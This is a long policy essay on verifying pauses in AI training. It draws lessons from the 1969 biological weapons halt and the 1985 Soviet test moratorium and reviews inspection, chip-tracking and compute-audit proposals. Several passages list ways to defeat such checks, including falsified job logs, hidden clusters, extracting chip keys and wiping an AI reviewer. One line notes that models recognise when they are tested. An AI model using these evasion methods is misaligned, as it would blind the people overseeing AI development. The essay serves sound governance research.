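Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to continue these arrangements. Anthropic could end METR's access without breaking any law, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lasts only four months. Rivals would probably find out if an evaluator left early, because METR and Apollo both publish accounts of their access. If a company promised to hold back a training run and then sent its evaluators home a week before the start date, its rivals would have good reason to suspect that the run had begun.

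## Two Cold War halts: biological weapons in 1969 and nuclear tests in 1985

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program. In August 1985, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests. Neither had an agreement that the other side would do the same. Both halts were real, and enough records are now public to compare what the rival believed with what happened. Nobody outside the laboratories can yet make that comparison for the AI pauses of 2026.

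### What the Americans closed

The United States carried out Nixon's order between 1970 and 1972. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal of the weapons and germs, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). Nixon turned Fort Detrick, where the army had kept most of the program, over to cancer research, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

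In August 1972 the Americans let four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour former weapons buildings. Nicholas Wade, who covered the visit for *Science*, wrote that they saw a building much as the army had left it, because its conversion to cancer research had hardly begun. Petrovsky later complained about the "superficiality" of his visit.

Petrovsky could have learned little from even a thorough tour. Scientists grow bacteria for vaccines in much the same equipment as bacteria for weapons, so an inspector has to judge what a laboratory is for. He also saw only the sites his hosts showed him. Like the foreign governments that Patell and Guest discuss, he had some evidence about the sites he knew of but no evidence that these were the only ones. By the time of the tour, 33 months after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet leadership had already approved an expansion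 of its own program.

### What the Soviets believed

Decades later, Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed scientists who had worked in secret Soviet weapons laboratories. All of them had attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

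The official Soviet story was that the Americans had shut their government laboratories and passed the weapons work to universities and private companies. No inspection of Fort Detrick could refute that. Leitenberg reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet intelligence failed to find any such work between 1971 and 1992. This failure is decent evidence that there was nothing to find, but it doesn't seem to have changed the briefings.

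It is harder to say what the leaders themselves thought. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, could read the raw reports and knew the American program was over. They did not have to pass this on. The GRU often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money from the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The Soviet government had also been falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, so its public disbelief after 1969 may have been only a continuation of that propaganda.

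American openness also caused some trouble. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article called "Ethnic Weapons", about engineered agents that would harm only some populations. Zilinskas thinks Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of Soviet biological weapons, would have taken it seriously, because a Soviet military journal was unlikely to print such an idea without official approval. Smirnov may have seen this public article as a sign of a secret program that did not exist, whereas Flyorov had been right to infer one from missing articles.

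### The Soviet program after 1969

In the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons program was doing badly. According to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it, and some officials thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's 1969 decision may have helped their case, because the Americans had justified it partly by saying that biological weapons were not militarily useful. A rival that agrees a program is not worth having can follow a halt without trusting the country that stopped first.

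The skeptics lost. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence in the party, wanted money for modern genetics, which Soviet biology had neglected for a generation. Colleagues recalled that he wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to develop weapons with the new techniques. He reportedly said that nobody there would pay for ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He argued that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering for weapons, and Smirnov took up that argument inside the General Staff.

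The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Central Committee had approved the expansion. Britain's draft treaty had provided for on-site verification, but the text that the Americans and Soviets negotiated did not. By Leitenberg's count, the program eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent if ordered to prepare for a major war.

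The West got its first detailed account of the program in 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain. The program had dozens of sites, yet no insider of that rank had come forward in some seventeen years. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had broken the treaty. The absence of leaks is decent evidence against a secret training run at an American company, but this record suggests it is much weaker evidence about a closed state.

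### The dispute over American disinformation

Meanwhile, part of the American government was telling the Soviets that the halt was a fraud. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, described in "Polyakov's Run" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2000) how Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general secretly working for the Americans, and other channels fed Moscow false reports of a hidden American program. Soviet leaders then intensified their own work.

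According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the army had run a deception about chemical and biological research since 1965. After November 1969 they sent messages through a double agent saying that offensive biological work was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

Several things favor Garthoff's argument. The messages reached Moscow between 1969 and 1971, when, by Zilinskas's account, the Soviet government decided on the new program. They came through a channel that Soviet intelligence had reason to trust more than a White House announcement. They also arrived when the existing program was weak and some officials wanted to end it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the program, as summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*,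 calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" but says only that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held.

That belief predated the messages. Garthoff himself found a reference in an archive index, though not the text, to a secret decree of August 1967 that cited an extensive American program, which existed at the time, and called for matching preparations. The Soviet program goes back to 1928, when no other country had one. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China, and no American halt could have removed that motive. Zilinskas listed six factors behind the Soviet decision. The deception was not among them, though one was the scientists' claim that the Soviet Union had to respond to similar American efforts.

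The date of the approval is also disputed. Leitenberg puts it at the end of 1971, while Garthoff pointed to January 1973, about a year and a half after the messages stopped. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they are unlikely to show what persuaded an earlier generation of leaders. The records that might show this are still secret.

On this evidence, the deception probably helped Smirnov win the argument, but he had other reasons for making it, and nobody can show that he would have lost without the deception. The deception did lose the United States any credit the country might have earned with the few Soviet officials who could have argued for following its example.

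### Gorbachev's halt and the American reply

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers continued them intensively, as a Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007). A second treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, but the United States had not ratified it by 1985.

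Gorbachev's halt began on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration refused and continued testing in Nevada. It said that the Soviets gave up little by stopping because they had just finished a series of tests, and that it could not be sure they would comply.

The first objection is that the pause fell in a natural gap, as LessWrong readers said of Anthropic's delayed run. This was reasonable in August 1985 but became weaker with each extension. If a country tests about once a month at random intervals, the chance of seeing no test for three months is about 5%, and for eighteen months it is less than one in a million. Real tests come in clusters, which makes a quiet few months more likely than that, but eighteen months without a test from a country that tested so often had to be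 deliberate.

### How a rival detects an underground test

The second objection was weaker than it sounded, because outsiders had been detecting Soviet tests for decades. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Distant instruments can detect large explosions, but smaller explosions require nearer instruments because the waves weaken as they travel, and the high-frequency ones fade first.

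Private researchers could also do some of this work. *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* (Sands, Norris and Cochran, 1986) included tests the American government had never announced, and broke down the tests at the two main Soviet sites by month.

The nuclear test halt produced at least one false alarm. On August 1, 1986, instruments recorded a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic test site in an area with few earthquakes. Recordings from the region could not show whether it was a test. Smith reported in *Geosciences* that data from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. There is no equivalent source of data for checking a suspicion about a secret laboratory.

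Measuring the size of an explosion is harder than detecting it. Seismologists use a formula of this kind:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log10(yield in kilotons)

*a* depends on the rock. Seismic waves lose less strength in the old, hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than in the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb registers as a bigger event there. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.75 and that *a* is 0.4 higher in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada value of *a* to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would estimate about 510 kilotons. Washington had accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and much of the argument was over how much to correct for the rock.

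### American instruments in Kazakhstan

On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) called the Soviet approval unprecedented. By mid-July American scientists had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

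The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the next step, a plan to lower more sensitive instruments into 300-foot-deep holes in January 1987. The instruments were expected to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons, tens of thousands of times smaller than the 150-kiloton limit.

The stations covered only part of the halt. The halt was eleven months old when the first instruments arrived, and the most sensitive ones were due only weeks before it ended. All three stations surrounded one test site, far from the other at Novaya Zemlya. A government determined to cheat could also have muffled a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

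Soviet motives were mixed. On July 9, 1986, the party leadership approved the seismic stations and, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), told its propaganda department to publicize them with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. The instruments would have recorded a test even though an American skeptic would have been right to call the stations propaganda. A rival can be sure of what such instruments record while still distrusting the motive for allowing them.

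### Why the invitation did not bring a matching halt

Under the agreement, Soviet scientists were supposed to set up stations around the Nevada site. Yevgeny Velikhov of the Academy of Sciences announced the mission in July, and the American team's leader expected the Soviets by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. They came to the United States in November but could not visit the proposed sites. The Reagan administration would give them access only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device that measures an explosion's force by how fast its shock wave crushes a buried cable. The Soviets replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for that.

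Each government offered the kind of verification that suited its own policy. Seismic stations help show that nobody is testing, which is useful to a country that wants tests to stop, while CORRTEX measures the size of large tests, which is useful to one that intends to continue them under a limit.

The stations had more effect in Congress. On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding halt. NRDC, which had an interest in claiming influence, credited its project with persuading key moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. House negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

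The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after almost nineteen months. The Americans in Kazakhstan learned that a test was coming and switched off their equipment, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported. By that spring the same thing had happened before every Soviet test of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*, and NRDC had begun to predict tests from the order to shut down. Its scientists could monitor the halt but not the tests that followed, though they learned at once that the halt was over. OpenAI's rivals did not learn at once in October 2026, when the company took 22 days to say that it had resumed training.

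Cooperation continued after the halt ended. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site to test how sensitive the stations were. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government measured one of the other's nuclear explosions, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The 1974 treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for verifying compliance.

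Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* (roughly, "The Soviet-American project"), give the scientists much of the credit. They argue that the talks were stuck until the project showed that mutual monitoring worked and that the Soviets had not exceeded the limit. But the 1988 experiment also gave the Reagan administration the better test measurements it had demanded two years earlier, and both countries went on testing. The United States did not stop until 1992, a year after Gorbachev declared a second halt, and by then the Soviet Union no longer existed.

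### Comparing the two halts

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear tests, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| What the halting state gave up | All its biological weapons and the program to develop them | Tests for almost 19 months |
| Signs a rival could detect from far away | Hardly any | Seismic waves from all but very small explosions |
| Access for outsiders | Reporters at the disposal, and one Soviet tour in 1972 | American instruments near one site from July 1986 |
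| What the rival said | The work went on in secret | The pause followed a test series, and nobody could guarantee compliance |
| What the rival did | Expanded its own program | Kept testing |

The Americans gave up more in 1969 than the Soviets did in 1985, since they destroyed their stocks while the Soviets kept every warhead, but the American halt was harder to prove. In principle, one secret laboratory anywhere in the United States would have violated it, and neither a tour nor the remains of burned munitions could rule that out. Gorbachev's halt was much easier to check because outsiders could have detected any sizable test.

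The better evidence did not improve the American response, however. The Reagan administration had reasons to test that had nothing to do with Soviet cheating, including wanting to develop new warheads, so removing its doubts about compliance could not have been enough. In prisoner's dilemma terms, proof of restraint matters only to a rival that would rather stop together than go on alone. NRDC's project changed some House votes because some members already wanted a joint halt but worried about verification, and it had little to offer officials who did not want one.

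### What carries over to AI training runs

Amodo wants AI verification to take inspiration from Project Vela, the American research program on detecting nuclear tests, and from the Joint Verification Experiment. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the history does support doing the research early. NRDC's team was able to get instruments running in Kazakhstan about six weeks after signing an agreement because governments had been funding seismology since around 1960. Inspectors invited by a laboratory or government to confirm a training pause next month would have far less to bring with them.

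The 1988 experiment also suggests how inspectors might learn to interpret unfamiliar evidence. Each side measured an explosion on the other's territory and compared methods, which helped them account for differences in rock. An AI developer could similarly run a known training job while inspectors recorded the site's power use, much as Scher and Thiergart propose. AI inspectors would also want to copy another advantage of seismometers, which record the force of an explosion but nothing about the bomb's design. The Soviets could therefore admit them without giving away the secrets they most wanted to keep.

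Unlike a nuclear test, a training run produces no seismic waves, and chips can switch from training models to serving customers much as fermenters can switch from making biological weapons to making vaccines. In these respects a data center is more like Fort Detrick than a nuclear test site, though it is easier to find than a secret laboratory.

Large training runs are also rarer than Soviet nuclear tests were. If a laboratory starts one every six months on average, at random times, there is a 79% chance that it starts none in any given six weeks, so even a rival that could detect every run would learn almost nothing from a six-week pause. By the same arithmetic as for the Soviet tests, the rival would have to detect no new runs for eighteen months to be as sure of a halt as the Americans could be after three months of Gorbachev's, and for nine years to be as sure as they could be after eighteen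 months.

The biological case also shows how new technology can make a halt less reassuring. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a country's present behavior is a poor guide to what it will do once a new capability has raised the stakes. Nixon gave up weapons that his government thought had little military use. Within about three years scientists had learned to splice genes, which promised more useful weapons, and Ovchinnikov could ask his government whether the Americans would really leave them alone. The Americans did, but nobody in Moscow could have known that from the 1969 decision. If a laboratory pauses when its next model looks like a modest improvement, its rivals have just as little reason to expect another pause when a later model could automate its research.

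## Proposals for inspection and technical verification

AI inspectors have no equivalent of the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, but researchers have begun to work out what inspectors could check instead. Some propose putting human inspectors inside the companies, some propose tracking chips and monitoring what they compute, and others have cataloged ways to check compliance with limits on research. These proposals concern agreements between governments, so a developer or state that slows down alone can use only parts of them.

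### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Whole-lab inspection needs the least technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes American inspectors working inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing jobs.

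Companies already collect most of this information. According to the commentary, most record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of experiments to keep track of their chips. Inspectors would therefore need permission to read these records but would not need new equipment. They could use AI agents to search them for anything suspicious.

With this access, inspectors could check the kinds of slowdown that are hardest to see from outside. To enforce a limit on AI doing AI research, they could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for. They could also measure how much compute goes to internal inference and how long agents work without supervision. To enforce a limit on post-training, they could look at which skills the training data targets and test how much the model improved. Inspectors with such access could have confirmed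 OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training while it was happening.

The main weakness is that inspectors would read records produced by the company they are inspecting. A company acting on its government's orders could keep false records or do the forbidden work somewhere else. To find hidden sites, AI Frontiers proposes making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, comparing these with the chips that companies declare, and checking satellite images and electricity use as a precaution. This would work better for new chips than for those already sold, some of which went to smugglers.

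A hidden site could also be small if the cheater only wanted to run a model, not train one. Barnett notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. If the model is good enough to do AI research, the cheater could use it on a small secret cluster to make progress that inspectors at the main laboratory would not see.

Governments could begin without inventing anything new, as AI Frontiers argues, but each would first need enough people who can read training code and whom it trusts to work in a rival's laboratory. Critics already doubt that METR's six embedded evaluators are enough for a general audit of Anthropic.

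### Counting chips and checking their work

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments first locate AI chips, then rule out sites that cannot support a large training run, and finally verify that the remaining sites are not carrying one out. National or international inspectors would do the checking, with the cooperation of the data centers' owners.

Inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to detect any removal. Chips could instead report their own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the owner extracts that key, another device can reply in the chip's place, so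 this method needs better protection against tampering than chips have had.

An operator could keep a register of everything its known chips do to show that they are not training a large model. Inspectors would check the register and add up the chip-hours they could not confirm. If that total were too small for a large training run, those chips could not have carried one out.

The share of chip-hours that inspectors would have to confirm depends on the number of sites. Under the assumptions behind the 17-day calculation for Colossus 2, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 278 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million a year, so inspectors would have to confirm 68% of its chip-hours to rule out one such run. But a developer can split a run between sites, so with ten sites of that size, inspectors would have to confirm about 97% of the total.

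Inspectors would need to rerun only a sample of the logged jobs. If the operator of the ten sites hid a run in 3% of the hours and covered it with false entries, inspectors who reran 100 equal-sized jobs chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, assuming a rerun always exposes one. The method also requires a data center that neither side can spy on or tamper with, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve.

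They find limits on the connections between chips especially promising. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. If it carried 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, an update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 29 days to send. Even if engineers compressed it a thousandfold, each update would take about 40 minutes, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

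This limit restricts reinforcement learning much less. A model's attempts at a task are mostly text, so a restricted site could produce them and send them to another site for training. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining in 2024 and acknowledged that agreements might later have to cover post-training and inference, where developers now make much of their progress.

A limit on the size of training runs also becomes less useful over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a developer could reach the same level with a ninth of the compute at the slower rate, or less than a three-thousandth at the faster one. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller sites.

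Physical inspections and chip counts are possible now. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research, and by 2026 engineers had begun small pilots. Amodo was building a system to re-run declared work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record evidence of a cluster's computing without hardware that both sides trust, but inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the work was permitted.

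Verification faces legal, commercial and sovereignty problems as well as technical ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of chip tracking, inspections and export controls, covers only technical feasibility. A technically feasible method may still be unacceptable to every government.

### Twenty-eight ways to check limits on research

Chip monitoring cannot catch a researcher who finds a better algorithm using very little hardware. Scher therefore asks how governments could verify limits on research and sorts 28 methods by target. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, support verification but are not checks themselves.

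| Target | Methods | Examples | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Projects in states that control their insiders well |
| Declared laboratories | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance registration of research plans | Work that employees do on other machines |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Everything on undeclared chips |
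| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Protecting algorithms, keeping models that can do AI research from spreading | Methods that have already leaked |

An international body with staff from several countries could do most of the checking, though whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would supply much of the evidence on secret projects. Scher thinks it would be straightforward to start using whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees. Monitoring what chips do would need much more research.

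Reviewing the code for large training runs could reveal some of the small experiments that inspectors miss. If a secret team discovered a better training method on a few dozen chips, it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors reviewing the code would ask where the unfamiliar method came from. The team could avoid the question only by training on hidden chips, which would limit the size of its model.

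Inspectors with little access could test finished models. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, a model that still improves suggests that somebody is cheating. The test can only justify further investigation, because researchers can't predict precisely how much a given change will improve a model, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

Scher thinks secret data centers are the hardest problem and automation will make it harder, because a secret project will then need chips but no human experts whose absence a rival might notice.

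Legal powers can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement with the same power might deter some cheating, but a rival shouldn't count on anyone using it.

### What one developer or state could adopt alone

A developer can let outsiders check a claim of its own choosing even without a treaty. Several parts of these proposals would work in this voluntary way, though each leaves some question unresolved.

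| Step | Who could take it | What a rival could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish total compute and the shares for research, safety and customers | A developer | Whether research received less compute | Whether the figures are true, unless an auditor checks them |
| Give a third party dated training plans before any pause | A developer | Whether a delayed run had really been due | Whether the original date was realistic |
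| Slow the links at one data center and let outsiders inspect them | A developer that controls the site | That the site cannot join a large pretraining run | What happens elsewhere, and reinforcement learning |
| Register all large groups of chips and protect whistleblowers | A state | How much compute the state has declared | Military and smuggled chips |
| Invite a rival's inspectors | A developer, probably with its government's consent | Whatever the terms let them see | Sites and records outside the terms |

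AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could publish how they divide their compute or share the figures with third parties. It says few are likely to do so on their own because disclosure would not help them compete. Its main proposal is a government requirement, such as using at least 70% of compute to serve outside customers, verified by auditors with extensive access inside the company.

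Even an accurate figure of 70% could mislead. A developer could sell model access to another company, which would use it to produce training data and sell that data back. The developer would count this as serving a customer, although the work improved its next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on customers' data. A developer that published its shares voluntarily would need to make the same promises for the figures to be informative.

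The same proposal offers a way to avoid disputes over what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. A company would set aside a share of its compute, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish the code and results of nearly everything it ran there. If it used that compute to make its models more capable, it would pay for all of the work while its competitors shared the benefit. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would be easier to believe if the company published the safety work it did with the model during the wait. But researchers might avoid using their best methods in work that competitors will read.

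The weakest point in Anthropic's November account was that no outsider had seen the original start date. Dated plans, shared in advance, would help with this. Scher proposes that laboratories register research plans with inspectors, so that nobody can claim to have broken a rule by accident. A developer could do something similar on its own by giving an evaluator its training schedule every quarter, with the date, size and chips for each planned run. If the developer later announced a delay, the evaluator could confirm the original date without publishing the rest of the schedule.

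The developer could also do this without showing anyone the plan at first. It would run the document through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publish the code. When it later released the plan, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that the document had not changed. Adding random characters to the file before hashing it would ensure that rivals can't test guesses about its contents. The developer could still cheat by publishing codes for several plans and revealing the most convenient one, so someone has to make sure that there is only one plan for each period.

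Neither method shows that the scheduled date was realistic. A developer that expected to start a run in January could register it for November and then announce a delay. Doing this repeatedly would be harder if the evaluator kept every schedule. If eight of the developer's last ten runs had started at least six weeks late, another six-week delay would be weak evidence of restraint.

Slowing the links at a data center would be more convincing than a promise, because the developer could not train there until it replaced the equipment. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that removes an option instead of penalizing its use. The developer could keep serving customers and would not have to show anyone its code. But rivals would have to believe that it had no other suitable site, so this approach would work best for a company with few large data centers.

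Inviting a rival's inspectors would be the boldest of these steps. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States slow down at home and offer China a reciprocal audit. An offer alone is weak evidence of a slowdown, since a country that expects to be refused gives up nothing by offering. The offer would be stronger evidence if it named the sites and dates, let the rival choose its own inspectors, and did not require the rival to open its laboratories in return.

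Barnett doubts that such steps can sustain restraint for long, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. He concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. Voluntary disclosure is therefore better suited to a delay of weeks or months, after which the developer can resume at full speed if its rivals have not responded.

### Openness and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must make each state open enough to assure the other that it is complying, but not so open that its own security is threatened. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the states reach no agreement even if both would prefer one. The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security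 Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that information gathered to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or military targets.

Whole-Lab Inspection is especially open to this objection. An inspector who can read all of a company's code and messages can learn how it trains models and where its defenses against theft are weak. Records of computing jobs show which data centers matter most. AI Frontiers also suggests that if a country refused inspection or later withdrew access, its rival could slow it down by sabotaging chip suppliers or attacking training runs. A government that read this would reasonably worry that inspectors were choosing targets for a future attack.

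AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would learn little that a determined government could not steal. Companies' secrets are already leaking, it says, because employees move between companies, insiders can be bribed or coerced, and state hackers can break into most laboratories.

This is partly right, but a spy who copies some files learns less than an inspector with permission to read everything. The leaks have not given Chinese laboratories everything, either. They still trail by several months, though ChinaTalk estimates that they would fall about twice as far behind if they could no longer follow American work. The argument also weakens as companies improve their security. Anthropic delayed its pretraining run partly to protect its model weights, and it could hardly invite Chinese inspectors to read its code at the same time.

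The commentary's comparison with nuclear inspections is inconclusive. American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades, but a count, like a seismic reading, does not reveal weapon designs. An inspector checking a limit on post-training has to look at the training data and methods, which are the developer's secrets.

A better approach is to limit what inspectors see. Scher describes AI systems that would read a laboratory's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research. The AI Futures Project points out that the laboratory could then shut down such a system and wipe its memory, which it cannot do with a human inspector. Amodo similarly proposes that each side check a short list of claims without seeing the other's weights, data or customer records.

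A rival has to place more trust in a narrow report than in a full set of records, because it has less to check the report against. If an AI reviewer wrote the report, the rival would want proof that the reviewer had read all the code and that nobody had manipulated its answers. AI Frontiers describes skeptics who expect a determined state to fake computing jobs by extracting keys from chips or even using lasers to change data inside them. Its commentary therefore favors human inspectors, although they see the most secrets.

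The two governments could also agree to publish all their AI research, which would leave few secret methods for inspectors to steal. The AI Futures Project recommends this as part of an international deal but finds it less desirable for the United States to do alone, since American companies would give their methods to competitors who gave nothing back.

Vaynman's later work suggests that the balance between openness and security can change. Her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarized by the New Books Network, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A proposal that Washington or Beijing rejects today might therefore succeed after a change of leadership.

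A developer slowing down alone has an advantage over governments negotiating a treaty, because it can choose a claim that reveals little, such as the date a training run began. It has less choice if its rivals are worried about something else, such as how it uses AI in its own research.

### How much warning a rival needs

Evidence of cheating is useful only if it arrives in time for the other side to respond. The response window is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly starts to advance. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how it changes during a pause. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader:

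follower's monthly progress = own research + *δ* × gap between leader and follower

The second part shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn. A leader that halts completely therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *u* is how much faster the follower was learning from the leader than from its own research when the leader stopped. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. In his full model, where the follower's research also speeds up over time, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

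If both countries agree to pause and the follower cheats later, the gap between them is the same as when the pause began, but both have kept building data centers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore has four times its original research capacity and needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

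A rule that cheating must be detected within ten months would work at the start of the pause but fail after a year, when the detection window is 8.61 months. The leader also needs time to restart its own program. If that takes two months, it has about 3.7 months to detect a breach at the two-year mark.

Gan then asks how good monitoring must be to deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time, and 1.0 for an open race. A country with a 32% chance of being caught in time can expect about the same payoff from cheating as from complying. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if an attempt would have a 68% chance of success. A government that wants protection from a rival willing to cheat despite a lower expected payoff would need much better monitoring.

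| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to discover cheating that is just short enough to deter it | Is the monitoring worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

Faster discovery costs more. With Gan's figures, the cost exceeds what either country gains from the pause once the discovery window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. If the cost stays the same but both countries also make a verified commitment to equal safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

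All of these numbers illustrate assumptions and are not estimates of what the United States or China could do. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are Gan's inputs, based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the model's result for the first day doesn't independently support them. He chose the payoffs without evidence. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

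Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. But in his simulation, the leader can restart on schedule after 36 months and still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. The danger of a temporary lead depends on what a country could do with it. Gan notes that the monitoring cost in his model covers only money and other resources. Adding the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe would shorten the agreement.

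The general point about compute is more reliable than the dates. A country that keeps buying chips during a pause shortens its rival's warning time each month, even if it trains nothing. Gan's results suggest that a promise to limit chip purchases would make a long slowdown easier to trust than a promise about training runs alone.

The same reasoning applies to rival companies, which have less time. In a version of Gan's model where the follower has as much compute as the leader but learns nothing from the leader, a laboratory three months behind would take about 2.6 months to catch up with one that stopped completely. Anthropic did not stop completely, but its six-week delay is more than half of that period. OpenAI's 22 days of silence after it resumed training would have taken up more than a quarter of the same period. An annual audit might suit two countries far apart in AI development,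 but laboratories three months apart would need reports within days.

### When more information makes a race worse

Coe and Vaynman worry about information that an inspector might exploit, but accurate information can be harmful even if nobody steals anything. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. It finds that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and about their own.

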